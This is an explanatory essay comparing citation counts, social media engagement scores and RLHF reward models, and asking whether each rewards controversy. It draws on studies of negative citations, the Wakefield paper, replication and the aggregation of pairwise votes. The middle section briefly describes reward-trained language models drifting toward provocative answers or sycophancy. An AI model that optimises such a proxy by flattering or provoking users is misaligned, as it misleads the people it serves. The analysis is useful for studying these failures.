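# Whether rewards based on engagement or approval favour controversy, as citation counts favour papers cited to refute them

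## Citation counts, engagement signals and reward models

A citation count is the number of later publications that refer to a given paper. Universities and search engines use these counts as a rough sign of quality. According to others' accounts of *The Efficiency Paradox* (2018), the historian of technology Edward Tenner points out that a paper that makes an incorrect claim about a fundamental topic can attract many citations from authors who set out to debunk it. Those citations also raise the count, so a high count is poor evidence that a paper is accurate.

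Counts of this kind are now widely used outside scholarship. Social media companies order posts partly by how many people reply to them or share them, and AI companies train chatbots to give answers that score highly on some measure of how people react. Whether these scores also favour controversy depends on what each one counts, and they differ more than the analogy with citations suggests.

### From citation index to citation count

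Tenner took a doctorate in German history and then worked as a science editor at Princeton University Press from 1975 to 1991, according to *Testing the Limits of Big Data*, a profile in the newspaper U.S. 1. His book *The Efficiency Paradox* is a general critique of the pursuit of efficiency, and citations are only one of its subjects. The contents list in Knopf Doubleday's *Media Center* includes a chapter on "How the Quest to Measure Elite Science Empowered Populist Culture", and a Library Journal review reproduced by Iowa City Public Library mentions both the algorithms that pick out the best journals and the ones behind web search. So Tenner was already connecting the scoring of scientists with the scoring of everything else.

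Authors cite earlier papers to rely on a result, borrow a method, fill in background, or say that the earlier paper is wrong. In 1955 the American information scientist Eugene Garfield proposed an index that would let a reader start from any paper and find the later ones that cited it, partly to help readers find criticism. As Garfield recalled in The Scientist's *I Had a Dream About Uncitedness*, the proposal opened with a quotation about the "uncritical citation of disputed data", which warned that critical notes lie buried in journals while readers go on rediscovering the studies they criticise. A student who looks up a disputed study in such an index finds the rebuttal listed under it. For that student, a refuting citation, meaning one intended to show that the cited paper is wrong, is about the most useful entry in the list.

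The Science Citation Index appeared in the 1960s. Garfield (2007), in *The Evolution of the Science Citation Index Search Engine*, described its purpose as the dissemination and retrieval of scientific literature. The journal rankings, which Garfield called a by-product, became available in 1975. A citation count records how many papers cite a result, but not which papers they are or what they say about it, so a rebuttal counts as much as a citation from somebody who built a career on the result.

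Several statistics are calculated from these counts. A journal's impact factor is the average number of citations that its articles from the previous two years received in the current year. If a journal published 145 articles in those two years, one extra citation raises its impact factor by about 0.007, even if the citing author calls the article worthless. A researcher's h-index is the largest number h such that h of their papers have at least h citations each. University committees consult figures like these when they decide whom to hire, promote or give tenure, and university rankings use them too. By 1974 an American scientist was in court fighting dismissal by a university, and the case raised the question of how to measure scientific performance objectively. A growing number of scientists thought the answer was to analyse citations.

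Citation counts are attractive because the only adequate way to judge a paper is to read it carefully or ask someone who has, and no committee with three hundred applicants can do that for every paper listed. In *Citation Statistics*, a report from the International Mathematical Union and two partner bodies, Adler, Ewing and Taylor describe a spreading demand for "simple and objective" methods of assessment, along with a belief that citation statistics are inherently more accurate. A citation count is objective in the sense that two people who count will agree, but it measures only how often other authors mentioned the paper.

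Google's founders, Larry Page and Sergey Brin, applied the same idea to the web. Their PageRank algorithm treats a link much as Garfield's index treats a citation, and gives more weight to links from pages that themselves attract many links. Physicists have since applied PageRank to journal citations. Scientific American's *Can a Google algorithm identify the best scientific research?* describes a version in which a paper gains rank when frequently cited papers cite it. This is more refined than plain counting, but it still relies on the assumption, stated in Nextgov's *For Google, Everything Is a Popularity Contest* (2017), that "a citation is a recommendation," as a link is. Tenner's debunked paper is a counterexample to that assumption.

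### Engagement and approval

PageRank is a ranking signal, a measurement that a search engine or feed uses to choose which items to show first. Most services combine many such signals, and a good number come from user behaviour.

An engagement signal is a number based on what people do with an item (reply, share, click, stay, return), whatever they think of it. Reposting a news story with the comment "this is nonsense" still adds one to its share count. An approval signal is a number based on people's stated judgement that an item is good, such as a count of thumbs-up clicks on a chatbot's answer. The distinction is not perfectly sharp, since a "like" on a friend's post can mean agreement, sympathy, or only that the reader has seen it.

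By these definitions, a citation count is an engagement signal, because it records that authors cited a paper but not what they thought of it. This limits how far Tenner's point applies to approval signals. A person who finds a chatbot's answer stupid can press thumbs-down, and no sensible designer would count that as a thumbs-up. An approval signal may still reward the wrong answers, but for a different reason.

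### How a reward trains a language model

A feed uses these numbers to choose among things people have already written, while AI developers use them to change what a system will write.

A language model takes in text and assigns a probability to every possible next word or word fragment. It builds an answer by drawing these one at a time, partly at random, so the same question can produce different answers. Training on a reward relies on this variation. The developer samples several answers to a question, and a scoring procedure gives each one a number, called the reward. The training algorithm then adjusts the model's parameters to make high-scoring answers more likely and low-scoring ones less likely.

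Suppose the question is whether a cold needs antibiotics, and four sampled answers score 2, 5, 5 and 8, for an average of 5. In a typical scheme, the adjustment makes the answer that scored 8 more probable and the answer that scored 2 less probable, and changes the other two little. After this is repeated over a very large number of questions, the model's ordinary answers resemble the high-scoring ones it used to produce only by luck. This kind of training is called reinforcement learning.

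Having people score every sample would be slow and expensive, so developers often train a reward model to predict a human or community reaction. Its output then serves as the score that another model learns to raise. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), people pick the better of two answers to the same question. Developers train the reward model on those choices until it generally gives the higher score to the answer that people picked. It can then score millions of new answers without human review. Developers commonly add a penalty that grows as the language model drifts away from its starting point, partly because a reward model's predictions become unreliable on answers unlike the ones it learned from.

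RLHF in this form uses an approval signal, but it doesn't have to. A developer could instead train the reward model to predict whether the user sends another message, which would make the score an engagement signal, or to predict how many citations a paper will collect. The step that adjusts the language model is the same in every case. It uses one number per answer, so training encourages only qualities that affect that number.

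### Two faults in a proxy

All of these scores are proxies, measurable quantities that people use in place of the thing they want, as a school uses exam marks in place of understanding. A proxy can work tolerably well while nobody is trying to influence it. Goodhart's law, named after the British economist Charles Goodhart, is the observation that a measure tends to stop being a good measure once it becomes a target. For example, students who aim for high marks can learn to pass the exam without understanding the subject.

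Goodhart's law doesn't predict how a particular proxy will fail. Scores based on people's reactions have two faults that are easy to confuse.

Citation counts and share counters are unsigned, meaning that a hostile reaction adds as much to the total as a friendly one. A high score can therefore reflect attacks rather than endorsement.

A score can also fail to distinguish true claims from false ones. People endorse claims because they are well written or familiar, or because they fit what people already believe. Even a score that recorded every endorsement and objection perfectly would rank a popular false claim above a less popular true one.

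The debunked paper in Tenner's example is both false and under attack, which is probably why the two faults are so easily confused. The debunkers have read the paper, found the mistake and explained it in print. Counting their citations discards that explanation, but someone could recover it by reading the citing sentences and build a signed score, in which hostile reactions count against the total.

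If a paper contains an error that nobody has noticed, all its citations may be favourable. Adding them up will not expose the error, even if critical ones are counted as negative, because the citing authors do not know about it.

Subtracting hostile citations from friendly ones can make citation scores a worse measure of whether a paper is correct. A correct paper that contradicts what most of its field believes might draw sixty hostile citations and forty friendly ones. An unsigned count would give it 100, but a signed score would give it minus 20, lower than a paper that nobody has ever cited. The signed score would accurately reflect the field's opinion of the paper, even though that opinion is wrong.

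A ranking can also fail to reflect quality when no hostility is involved. Jones, in *Creating Networks Through Search*, argues that PageRank's main function is to find hubs in the web's network of links, rather than good pages, and that it denies users the independence and diversity that a crowd needs to judge well. Tenner made a similar complaint in an interview with Knowledge at Wharton, that social media tend to reinforce what is already there. If people find a page because it ranks highly and then link to it, the page's score partly reflects its earlier score, whether or not anyone has checked the page.

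### When the number becomes a reward

Either fault does limited damage while the score is only a passive measure. A librarian who chooses journals by citation count, for example, will buy a few bad ones. The damage grows once someone's salary or audience depends on the score. If hostile citations raise it as much as friendly ones, an author with nothing sound to offer can still benefit from being provocative. And if false claims don't lower it, authors aren't rewarded for checking their work.

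A reward based on engagement can make a language model more provocative without anyone intending it. A scientist who chases citations still has to consider colleagues, reputation and perhaps conscience, whereas training adjusts a model almost entirely by its score. If the reward is the number of replies and irritating answers draw the most, training makes those answers more likely, just as it would favour polite ones under a different score. But the model has to produce irritating answers occasionally before training can amplify them, and useful or charming answers may draw more replies. Rewarding approval may well discourage irritating answers, since a person who feels insulted can pick the other answer. The more obvious danger there is sycophancy, a model's tendency to say what the user wants to hear at the expense of accuracy.

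Languagehat's *How Citations Ruined Science* quotes an essay arguing that scientific life once ran on personal reputation and mutual acquaintance, that it now runs on assessments derived from citations, and that this shift explains why some researchers are so eager to produce shoddy papers with AI. Biagioli and Lippman, in *Introduction*, the opening chapter of a book on academic misconduct, describe authors and editors who have gone beyond tweaking their numbers and now manufacture the evidence, for example by creating citations to their own work or their own journal. They argue that reliance on metrics not only motivates such manipulation but also makes it possible.

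None of these tricks involves provoking anyone. Padding the literature with friendly citations looks easier and safer than publishing an outrageous claim and waiting for rebuttals. The number of citations an author could gain from rebuttals depends on how often scientists cite papers to refute them.

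## How many citations refute the paper they cite

People who worked with citation counts knew of this problem long before Tenner described it. In *The Footnotes of Science*, Aaronson (1975) listed it among the awkward questions about rating scientists by their citation counts: "What if a paper is cited because it is sloppy or in error?" Aaronson worked at the Institute for Scientific Information, which Garfield founded and which published the Science Citation Index.

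### Early replies to the objection

Aaronson's article offers one reply, which is to identify hostile citations and treat them separately. Robert Davies, John deCani and Nancy Goeller of the University of Pennsylvania had developed statistical routines whose corrections included identifying derogatory citations and self-citations. They applied these routines to the papers of the biochemist whose dismissal had gone to court, and to those of every professor in the same department, and concluded that the biochemist's work was of full professorial stature.

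The other reply is that the errors cancel out in the total. Davies argued that each author chooses subjectively what to cite, but that these biases mostly cancel out across all publishing scientists. The sociologists Jonathan and Stephen Cole conceded that a controversial subject can affect a citation count, but held that large differences in citations reflect differences in quality. Garfield's list of the 50 authors cited most in 1967 supports their view. Six of them already had a Nobel Prize, and six more had won one by the time Aaronson wrote.

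But this evidence concerns scientists rather than individual papers. One refuted paper among fifty good ones may have little effect on a scientist's total of thousands of citations. So citation counts can identify eminent scientists and still be a poor indicator of whether a particular paper is right, which was Tenner's point.

Garfield took up the objection in *Is citation analysis a legitimate evaluation tool?*, a 1979 paper adapted from a book chapter, which describes negative citations as citations to "incorrect results worthy of attack". The word "worthy" can be read as a defence of citation counts, since few scientists bother to attack a result that doesn't matter. Lazarev makes that defence openly in *On negative citations and the importance of being accurate*, arguing that, with very rare exceptions, a paper that draws a negative citation has stimulated the citing author's thinking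 and helped to sharpen the argument. The citing author has therefore used the paper, and Lazarev takes use as a sign of value. But Lazarev treats a paper's quality as a separate matter, so this reply defends the citation count only as a measure of influence, not of accuracy.

Garfield was still unworried in the late 1990s, and reported that he had never seen a documented case in which accumulated improper citations had distorted a citation analysis. For a long time, hostile citations were hard to count because someone had to read each citing sentence. Software that classifies these sentences has since made large counts possible.

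### Counting hostile citations

*The incidence and role of negative citations in science* (Catalini, Lacetera and Oettl, 2015) analysed the 762,355 citations in 15,731 articles that the Journal of Immunology published between 1998 and 2007. A team of immunology researchers sorted 15,000 citing passages by hand. They marked a citation as negative if it reported a failure to replicate an earlier result, or a disagreement or inconsistency with earlier results, theory or literature. They marked everything else as "objective". A naive Bayes classifier, a program that learns which features of a text tend to go with each label, then sorted the rest.

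The program labelled 18,304 citations, or about 2.4%, as negative. Of the 146,891 different papers the articles cited, 10,405 (7.1%) received at least one negative citation, and those papers averaged about 1.8 each. Other journals would have added more, but 1.8 citations from ten years of a large specialist journal is a small gain for an author who hopes to be cited more through rebuttals.

Even this figure overstates how often scientists refute each other, because the study also counted milder disagreements as negative citations. In one of the published examples, a paper reports findings that differ from those of an earlier team, which had reported a certain protein in the corneas of patients or animals with a herpes infection. In another, a positive finding "stands in contrast" to the negative results of a study that had screened 100 blood serum samples from melanoma patients. Neither sentence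 is a claim that the earlier paper was wrong, and a difference in samples or technique could explain both conflicts. Catalini and colleagues didn't separate these cases from outright refutations, so the share of refuting citations among those they labelled must be below 2.4%, perhaps well below.

However, the classifier may have missed politely phrased criticism. Catalini and colleagues raise this possibility for criticism of theories and methods, which can be worded more subtly than criticism of results. Scientists can also leave a paper they think is worthless out of their reference lists, which no classifier will detect.

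Papers that received at least one negative citation had a higher median citation count than papers that received none. Catalini and colleagues interpret this as a sign of quality, arguing that scientists scrutinise the work they care about. Some of the pattern is probably just arithmetic, because a paper with more citations has more chances to receive a negative one. If every citation had an independent 2.4% chance of being negative, a paper with five citations would have about an 11% chance of receiving at least one negative citation, and a paper with a hundred would have about a 91% chance. On this account, criticism does little to explain why the criticised papers have more citations.

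A better test is whether papers gain more citations after they are criticised. Catalini and colleagues matched 7,741 negatively cited papers with others of similar age and citation history that had received an objective citation instead. The two groups received similar numbers of citations for years, and after eight years or more the criticised papers fell slightly behind. This is evidence against the idea that criticism attracts citations. It is only weak evidence that criticism reduces them because, as Catalini and colleagues acknowledge, a single critical sentence may go unnoticed.

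Negative citations might be unusually rare in immunology. As a small check, Catalini and colleagues classified 2,860 citations by hand in the mathematics section of the journal PLOS ONE, and found that 1.7% were negative.

Lamers, Boyack and colleagues (2021), in *Investigating Disagreement in the Scientific Literature*, used a less precise method on a much larger sample. They searched about 145 million citing sentences, from nearly 4.8 million papers in Elsevier journals, for phrases that signal disagreement. Some queries were single terms such as "no consensus", and others paired a term such as "contrary" with a nearby word such as "studies" or "results". For each of 65 queries, two team members independently read a sample of about 50 sentences. The team kept the 23 queries for which both readers accepted at least 80% of the sample as disagreement. Those queries matched 455,625 sentences,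 or 0.31% of the total.

Lamers and colleagues use a wider definition than Catalini in one respect, because they count a sentence that merely reports a controversy, even when the citing author takes no side. But their search misses any disagreement expressed without its search terms, and they deliberately gave up coverage to keep false hits rare. When they relaxed the threshold to 70%, the number of sentences rose above 650,000, or roughly 0.45%. They also report another team's estimate that 0.8% of citations dispute the cited work. They say the strength of their own figures is in comparing fields.

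In that comparison, the rate of disagreement varied tenfold between fields. Disagreement appeared in 0.61% of citing sentences in the social sciences and humanities, 0.41% in biomedicine and health, 0.29% in the life and earth sciences, 0.15% in the physical sciences and engineering, and 0.06% in mathematics and computer science. Within these fields, the rate was higher for socially oriented subjects such as health policy, and for subjects such as palaeontology, whose researchers cannot easily run experiments and have to argue from limited evidence. The rate also seems to depend on the counting method. Reading by hand gave 1.7% for one set of mathematics papers, while phrase searching gave 0.06% for mathematics and computer science together, and the choice of journals probably doesn't explain most of that difference.

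Lamers and colleagues also looked at which papers drew the most disagreement. Many of them concern a long dispute among geologists about how the North China Craton, an ancient block of the Earth's crust, formed. Another is a brain-imaging paper that others regard as an improvement in method and cite to contrast it with other methods. A simple count of hostile-sounding sentences would have counted those citations against the paper.

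Their preliminary analysis found no evidence that papers gained citations in the years just after somebody disagreed with them, although an earlier analysis by another researcher had linked conflict with higher citation. Papers that expressed disagreement with others did collect more citations over their lifetimes. Disagreement itself may attract citations, but long review articles that survey a controversy also express a lot of disagreement and tend to be cited often anyway. In immunology, Catalini and colleagues found no difference in citations between papers that criticised others and papers that didn't.

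All of these rates are low, so subtracting negative citations instead of adding them would change most papers' scores very little. At the highest rate, 2.4%, a typical paper with 100 citations has two or three negative ones, so its score would fall from 100 to about 95.

### The Wakefield paper

One paper is an exception to these averages and fits Tenner's description almost perfectly. In February 1998 The Lancet published a study by Andrew Wakefield and twelve co-authors that purported to show a link between autism and the measles, mumps and rubella vaccine. As the review *Paracetamol in pregnancy* recounts, the study was fraudulent, vaccination rates in the UK fell sharply and measles outbreaks followed. Several large studies have since found no association, including a Danish one of 657,461 children. Ten of Wakefield's twelve co-authors withdrew the paper's interpretation in 2004, and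 The Lancet retracted the whole paper in 2010.

*Assessment of Citations of the Retracted Article by Wakefield et al* (Suelzer, Deal and colleagues, 2019) found 1,211 works that had cited the Wakefield paper by March 2019. In 2014, only about one in 4,000 works in the Web of Science database had more than 1,000 citations. The Wakefield paper ranked ninth by citations among more than 57,600 references on autism, and second among more than 900 references on measles vaccines.

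Two members of the team independently read each of the 1,153 English-language works in which they could locate the citation, and the whole team settled disagreements. They classed 838 works (72.7%) as negative, meaning that the citing author disputed, corrected, questioned or criticised the paper. Only 94 (8.2%) affirmed it, and Wakefield was an author of 15 of those. Another 106 mentioned it in passing without comment, and most of the rest used it as background. Well before the retraction, critics were pointing out that the sample was small and that there was no epidemiological evidence of an increased risk.

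The method raises the negative share somewhat, because a single critical mention was usually enough for a citing work to be classed as negative. But differences in counting method can't explain the gap between 2.4% and 72.7%. Taking the sign of the citations into account changes the total here from 1,153 to minus 744 (94 affirmative works minus 838 negative ones).

The Wakefield paper probably drew so much criticism because parents were refusing a vaccine, and doctors and epidemiologists had to respond in print. A wrong paper about, say, the effect of room temperature on generosity doesn't endanger anyone's health. Refuting it takes months and earns little credit, so most scientists who notice the mistake spend their time on other work. The Wakefield case shows that rebuttals can make a paper famous, but it is a poor guide to how wrong papers usually get their citations.

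### Findings that fail to replicate

Replication offers a way to identify ordinary wrong papers without relying on complaints about them. Researchers repeat a published study with new data and see whether the effect appears again. Results that fail to replicate are on average less trustworthy than results that hold, though a failure doesn't prove the original false. The repeat may differ in some way that matters, or it may miss a real effect by chance.

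In *Nonreplicable publications are cited more than replicable ones*, Serra-Garcia and Gneezy (2021) looked up Google Scholar citations up to the end of 2019 for 80 papers from three large replication projects. The projects had chosen their papers by objective criteria. In them, 39% of the psychology experiments replicated, as did 61% of 18 economics studies and 62% of 21 studies from *Nature* and *Science*.

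Papers that failed to replicate had on average 153 more citations than papers that replicated, or almost 16 more a year. (The article's phrase "153 times less" means a difference of 153 citations, not a ratio.) Papers in Nature and Science averaged about 40 citations a year in that period, and papers in the psychology journals concerned averaged between three and six.

The citation gap existed before the replication results came out, when nobody could have cited a paper for failing to replicate. This is evidence against explaining the gap by Tenner's effect, in which bad papers gain citations from people refuting them. Serra-Garcia and Gneezy also examined how 34 of the failed papers were cited after the replication project had appeared. Of the roughly 2,000 citing papers they could read, only 12% acknowledged the failure. The share was 15% for the Nature and Science papers, 9% for economics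 and 12% for psychology.

Acknowledgements of failure are too few to explain the gap of 16 citations a year. If 12% of citations acknowledge the failure, the average failed paper would need about 133 citations a year for these to account for the gap, more than three times the average for Nature and Science. Most of the surplus must come from authors who rely on the finding, or who mention it without checking whether it has held up.

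These two groups are hard to tell apart. An author may also have private doubts, or may have finished writing before the replication came out. Delay cannot be the whole explanation, because the share of psychology citations that mentioned a failed replication reached 21% in 2018 and then dropped to 7% in 2019. The uncritical authors were not obviously marginal either, since papers that cited a failed finding collected about 26 citations each and papers that cited a successful one about 24, a difference that could easily be chance.

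Serra-Garcia and Gneezy suggest that journals accept weaker evidence when a result is more interesting. They cite markets in which experts bet on whether findings would replicate. The experts predicted the outcomes well, and the papers they expected to fail had more citations. Serra-Garcia and Gneezy acknowledge that their study can't show that referees lower their standards. If they are right, though, citation counts reward surprising claims mainly through people who like the claims, so a scientist who wanted to exploit this would try to please colleagues rather than anger them.

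Eighty papers is a small sample. In *Failing to replicate predicts citation declines in psychology*, Clark, Connor and Isch (2023) compared citations to 228 psychology papers before and after each failed to replicate, allowing for the usual rise and fall in citations as a paper ages. The failure was associated with a 14% decline, from a predicted 24.1 citations a year to 20.8, and the decline grew with time.

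This conflicts less with Serra-Garcia and Gneezy's findings than it seems to. They asked whether papers that failed to replicate have more citations than papers that replicated, while Clark and colleagues asked whether a published failure to replicate reduces a paper's own citations. A paper can lose some citations after a failed replication and still have more than papers that replicated. Serra-Garcia and Gneezy found no significant narrowing of the gap, but with so few papers they could have missed a modest one.

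The decline is a more direct test of Tenner's mechanism than any count of negative sentences, because a failed replication is about as clear a rebuttal as psychology produces. If rebuttals attracted citations, a paper's citations should rise after a failed replication, but they fall. Clark and colleagues quote estimates that between 3% and 12% of the remaining citations are critical. If those estimates apply to their sample, uncritical citations fell by between 16% and 24%. They caution that psychologists were becoming more sceptical in general during these years, which might have lowered citations even without the replications. The overall decline is also small, since a paper still receives about six sevenths of the citations it would have received without the failed replication.

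### Do wrong papers really get more citations?

The evidence that failed findings attract extra citations is weaker than the title of Serra-Garcia and Gneezy's paper suggests. Clark and colleagues describe two other analyses of the psychology project in which successful replication was associated with more citations, although neither result was statistically significant. *Low replicability can support robust and efficient science*, a simulation study based on observed citation patterns in psychology, reports that citations do not predict replicability in either direction. *Bayesian estimation reveals that reproducible models in Systems Biology get more citations* found the opposite pattern in its field. In its data for 2013 to 2020, papers with reproducible models received on average 3.4 more citations than the others, or about 30% more. However, reproducing a model means getting a published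 computer model to give its published output again, which is an easier test than repeating an experiment on new people. Other scientists can also build on a model that runs, which gives them a practical reason to cite it.

In medicine, highly cited studies often have no suitable replication to compare them with. *Estimating the replicability of highly cited clinical research (2004–2018)* identified 89 highly cited clinical studies and found a replication that met its criteria for only 24 of them.

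SCORE, a research program in the social sciences, published its main results in April 2026. *Investigating the replicability of the social and behavioural sciences* (Tyner et al., 2026) reports attempts to replicate 274 claims from 164 papers in 54 journals. That is twice as many papers as Serra-Garcia and Gneezy had, from a much wider range of journals. The results announced in *Large-Scale Collaboration Releases New Findings on Research Credibility* (Center for Open Science, 2026) concern how well findings hold up and whether people or machines can predict it, so they don't settle the question about citations. The program's data are public, so anyone could match the 164 papers with their citation counts.

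For now, it is safer to say that a high citation count is little help in predicting whether a finding will replicate than to say that it is evidence against the finding. Even the weaker claim is a problem for a committee that uses the count as a sign of quality.

### Citations after retraction

Retraction is the strongest warning a journal can attach to a paper. Authors who still cite the paper without comment have either missed the warning or ignored it, so retracted papers are useful for studying careless citation.

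Woo and Walsh (2024), in *On the shoulders of fallen giants*, examined 2,123 retracted articles published between 1980 and 2016 and 94,871 articles that cited them. On average, between 38% and 44% of the citations came after the retraction. Not all of these are mistakes, because a journal may retract a paper for plagiarism when the copied findings may be sound, and an author can cite a retracted paper as an example of misconduct. Woo and Walsh argue that an author with a good reason to cite a retracted paper should at least mention the retraction.

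Woo and Walsh used the citations to compare two accounts of how authors find references: engaged search, in which they read papers thoroughly before citing them, and heuristic search, in which they go by outward signs such as the topic and the journal's reputation. They measured how far each citing article was from the retracted article's field by using a language-processing model to compare the two texts. Citations made after retraction were more likely to come from distant fields, and the association was much stronger for papers in high-status journals. This would be expected if some authors, when citing work outside their field, rely on a famous journal's name instead of reading the paper.

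In Catalini's immunology data, negative citations within the first five years after publication were more likely to come from other immunology journals and from scientists linked to the cited authors through shared co-authors. They were less likely to come from scientists working within 150 miles of the cited authors, perhaps because it is awkward to criticise a local colleague in print. So the people best placed to spot an error are a fairly small group of specialists, while people in any field can keep citing the paper without knowing about the error. As a paper becomes better known, the number of people citing it unaware of the error can grow much faster than the number of specialists able to spot it.

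There are other signs of casual citing. Readers in the 1970s who classified the citations in samples of physics articles judged 41% to be perfunctory in one sample and 20% in another. Both figures are many times the share classed as negative in modern counts. Misprinted references also pass from one paper to the next, which is hard to explain unless some authors copy references from each other's lists.

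Some researchers cited even the Wakefield paper, whose retraction made headlines, with the same carelessness, though on a smaller scale. Suelzer and colleagues found that 142 of the 502 citing works published from 2011 to 2018 (28%) mentioned neither the partial retraction nor the full one. This share fell over time, to seven of 61 works in 2018. One cause is that some databases flag a retraction on the screen without changing the paper's title, so the warning is easy to miss once an author has saved the reference in citation software. An author who saved it before the retraction may never see a warning.

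Many of the works that left out the retraction still criticised Wakefield, so their readers got some warning. Readers of works that cite less notorious retracted papers often get no warning at all.

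## What different scores do with disagreement

Rebuttals add little to most citation counts because scientists rarely write them. On a social media site a reply takes seconds, so hostile reactions can make up much more of the total. A small model with invented numbers illustrates how these reactions affect different scores.

### Three items and three scores

Suppose N people see an item. A share a of them agree with it, and each of those reacts (by replying or sharing, say) with probability p. A share d disagree, and each of those reacts with probability q. Everyone else is indifferent and does nothing. On average the item collects Nap friendly reactions and Ndq hostile ones, and a designer can turn these into a score in several ways:

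- The unsigned count adds them together: N(ap + dq).
- The signed score subtracts the hostile ones: N(ap − dq).
- The approval-only count leaves the hostile ones out: Nap. A like button with no dislike button beside it works this way.

Suppose each item has 1,000 viewers, with p = 0.05 and q = 0.20, so people who disagree are four times as likely to react as people who agree.

| Item | Agree | Disagree | Unsigned count | Signed score | Approval-only count |
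|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| True item | 60% | 5% | 40 | 20 | 30 |
| Provocative falsehood | 30% | 50% | 115 | −85 | 15 |
| Pleasing falsehood | 80% | 2% | 44 | 36 | 40 |

The provocative falsehood gets 15 friendly reactions and 100 hostile ones. It therefore ranks first by a wide margin on the unsigned count, but last on both the signed score and the approval-only count. But the pleasing falsehood ranks first on those two scores. The true item doesn't rank first on any of the three, and it ranks last on the unsigned count.

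A true item that 30% of viewers agreed with and 50% disagreed with would get the same scores as the provocative falsehood. The signed score would rank it low, as it would a correct paper that most of its field rejects.

### When provocation pays

An author can raise an item's score by changing how viewers feel about it. The expected unsigned count rises by q when an indifferent viewer becomes hostile, and changes by q − p when a friendly viewer does, so the second change also raises the count whenever q is greater than p. With the numbers above, the count still rises if the author loses three friendly viewers to indifference for every hostile viewer gained.

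A signed score falls by q when an indifferent viewer turns hostile and by p + q when a friendly one does. The approval-only count falls by p when a friendly viewer turns hostile, but doesn't change when an indifferent one does. An author can therefore raise the approval-only count by winning a few friends while enraging many strangers. If a post turns 10 indifferent viewers friendly and another 100 hostile, the approval-only count rises by 0.5, while the signed score falls by 19.5.

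Converting friends into enemies raises the unsigned count only if q exceeds p. When two different items compete, a provocative item can win with a lower q because it leaves fewer people indifferent. In the table, 35% of viewers are indifferent to the true item, against 20% for the provocative falsehood. The falsehood has the higher unsigned count as long as q is above about 0.033, so it would win even if hostile viewers were almost a third less likely to react than friendly ones.

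Whether q exceeds p in practice seems to depend on the kind of reaction. In *The Influence of the Vocal Few*, Donati and Song (2026) advertised posts on racial justice to about 135,000 Facebook users and found that opponents mostly wrote comments, while supporters mostly used one-click reactions such as likes. In heavily Republican areas, 1.3% of the people reached wrote a comment, against 0.8% in heavily Democratic areas. Supportive comments stayed near 0.3% in both, so the extra comments were not supportive. One-click reactions were less common in Republican areas (7.5%) than in Democratic ones (10%), and more than nine in ten of them were friendly.

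A feed that counted a comment and a click equally would therefore score these posts higher in Democratic areas. If it gave a comment more than five times the weight of a click, it would score them higher in Republican areas, where people liked them less. These rates are only a rough guide to p and q, because the areas also differ in other ways, such as age, and Facebook's advertising system chose which users saw the posts.

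The model also treats p and q as fixed, although one person's reaction can affect the next person's. In a second experiment, Donati and Song showed the posts to about a million new users with no comments, two supportive comments, two opposing comments, or one of each. Compared with no comments, opposing comments raised later comments, reactions and shares by roughly 43% and link clicks by 15%. Supportive comments had little effect. An unsigned count therefore includes both the opposing comment and the further reactions it attracts. But in a companion survey, opposing comments reduced donations to the organisation behind the posts by 7.2%.

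People also differ in how often they react to content they agree with, which gives extreme content another way to rise. D'Ignazi, Fraxanet and colleagues (2025), in *Rewarding Engagement and Personalization in Popularity-Based Rankings Amplifies Extremism and Polarization*, had participants choose from a ranked list of news articles and, if they wished, highlight the one they had clicked. Clicks and highlights moved an article up the list for later participants. People preferred articles that matched their own politics, and those with more extreme views highlighted more. When highlights counted heavily and the left, centre and right each had their own ranking, participants clicked on more extreme articles than under a neutral ranking. The experiment changed the weight of highlights and the number of rankings together, so only the simulations separate their effects.

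This mechanism doesn't need hostile reactions, so it remains even when they aren't counted. Suppose the 30% who agree with the provocative falsehood are enthusiasts who react with probability 0.15 instead of 0.05. The provocative falsehood then gets 45 friendly reactions and beats the pleasing falsehood on the approval-only count. It still comes last on the signed score, at −55.

### Comparing answers in pairs

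When a developer pays raters to judge every pair of answers they are shown, the score doesn't depend on how likely people are to react. Every rater has to vote, and a furious rater's vote counts the same as a mildly irritated one's.

To turn these votes into scores, developers usually rely on the Bradley–Terry model, a formula that statisticians also use to rate sports teams from their results. If answer X has score x and answer Y has score y, the model puts the probability that a rater picks X at

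e^x / (e^x + e^y).

Equal scores give 50%, a lead of 1 gives 73%, and a lead of 2 gives 88%. Training adjusts the scores until these probabilities fit the raters' choices as closely as possible.

The formula assumes that all raters judge on the same underlying scale and differ only through random noise. *Diverging Preferences* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2024) examined cases where raters disagreed and found that most disagreements had causes such as underspecified requests or different tastes in style. Collecting more votes averages out noise, but it won't make people who like short answers agree with people who like long ones.

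Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023), in *Distributional Preference Learning*, proved that when a developer pools the votes of people who disagree and fits a single set of scores, those scores rank the answers in the same order as a voting method called the Borda count. In this setting, an answer's Borda count is its average win rate against the other answers.

*AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* (Halpern, Micha and colleagues, 2026) gives a short proof that the scores rank answers by their real average win rates. At the best fit, the model's predicted average win rate for each answer equals the real one. A higher score always means a higher predicted average, and therefore a higher real average. The result holds for unlimited data and a separate, freely adjustable score for each answer, and real reward models have neither.

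The same procedure works for the three items from the table. If each rater picks the item they feel better about and tosses a coin when they feel the same about both, and if opinions on the three items are independent, the average win rates are about 70% for the pleasing falsehood, 57% for the true item and 24% for the provocative falsehood. The signed score ranks them in the same order.

### How a divisive answer can lose or win

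A Borda count doesn't always put the divisive answer last, and can even put it first. Suppose a user asks a chatbot whether zoos should exist. The divisive answer calls for closing them all, the balanced answer weighs the arguments, and the vague answer says that it depends. Of 100 raters, 55 rank them divisive, balanced, vague. The other 45 rank them balanced, vague, divisive.

The divisive answer wins 55% of the votes against each of the others, so its average is 55%. The balanced answer wins 45% against the divisive one and 100% against the vague one, so its average is 72.5%. The vague answer averages 22.5%. The balanced answer has the highest score, although a majority prefers the divisive one to it. A Bradley–Terry model fitted to these votes would predict that 63% of raters choose the balanced answer over the divisive one, but only 45% do.

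If a paraphrase of the balanced answer replaces the vague one, and raters split evenly between the two balanced versions, the divisive answer still averages 55% but each balanced version falls to 47.5%. The divisive answer now wins, although no rater has changed their mind about zoos. Halpern and colleagues describe this sensitivity to near-duplicates as a particular problem for language models, which tend to produce many wordings of the same answer. One remedy in their survey gives less weight to answers with many close neighbours, but someone has to decide what counts as close.

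The ranking also depends on how the developer records the votes. Many developers collect several opinions on each pair of answers and keep only the majority's choice. With the original three answers, the divisive one then beats both of the others and comes first, and the 45 people who ranked it last have no effect on the result.

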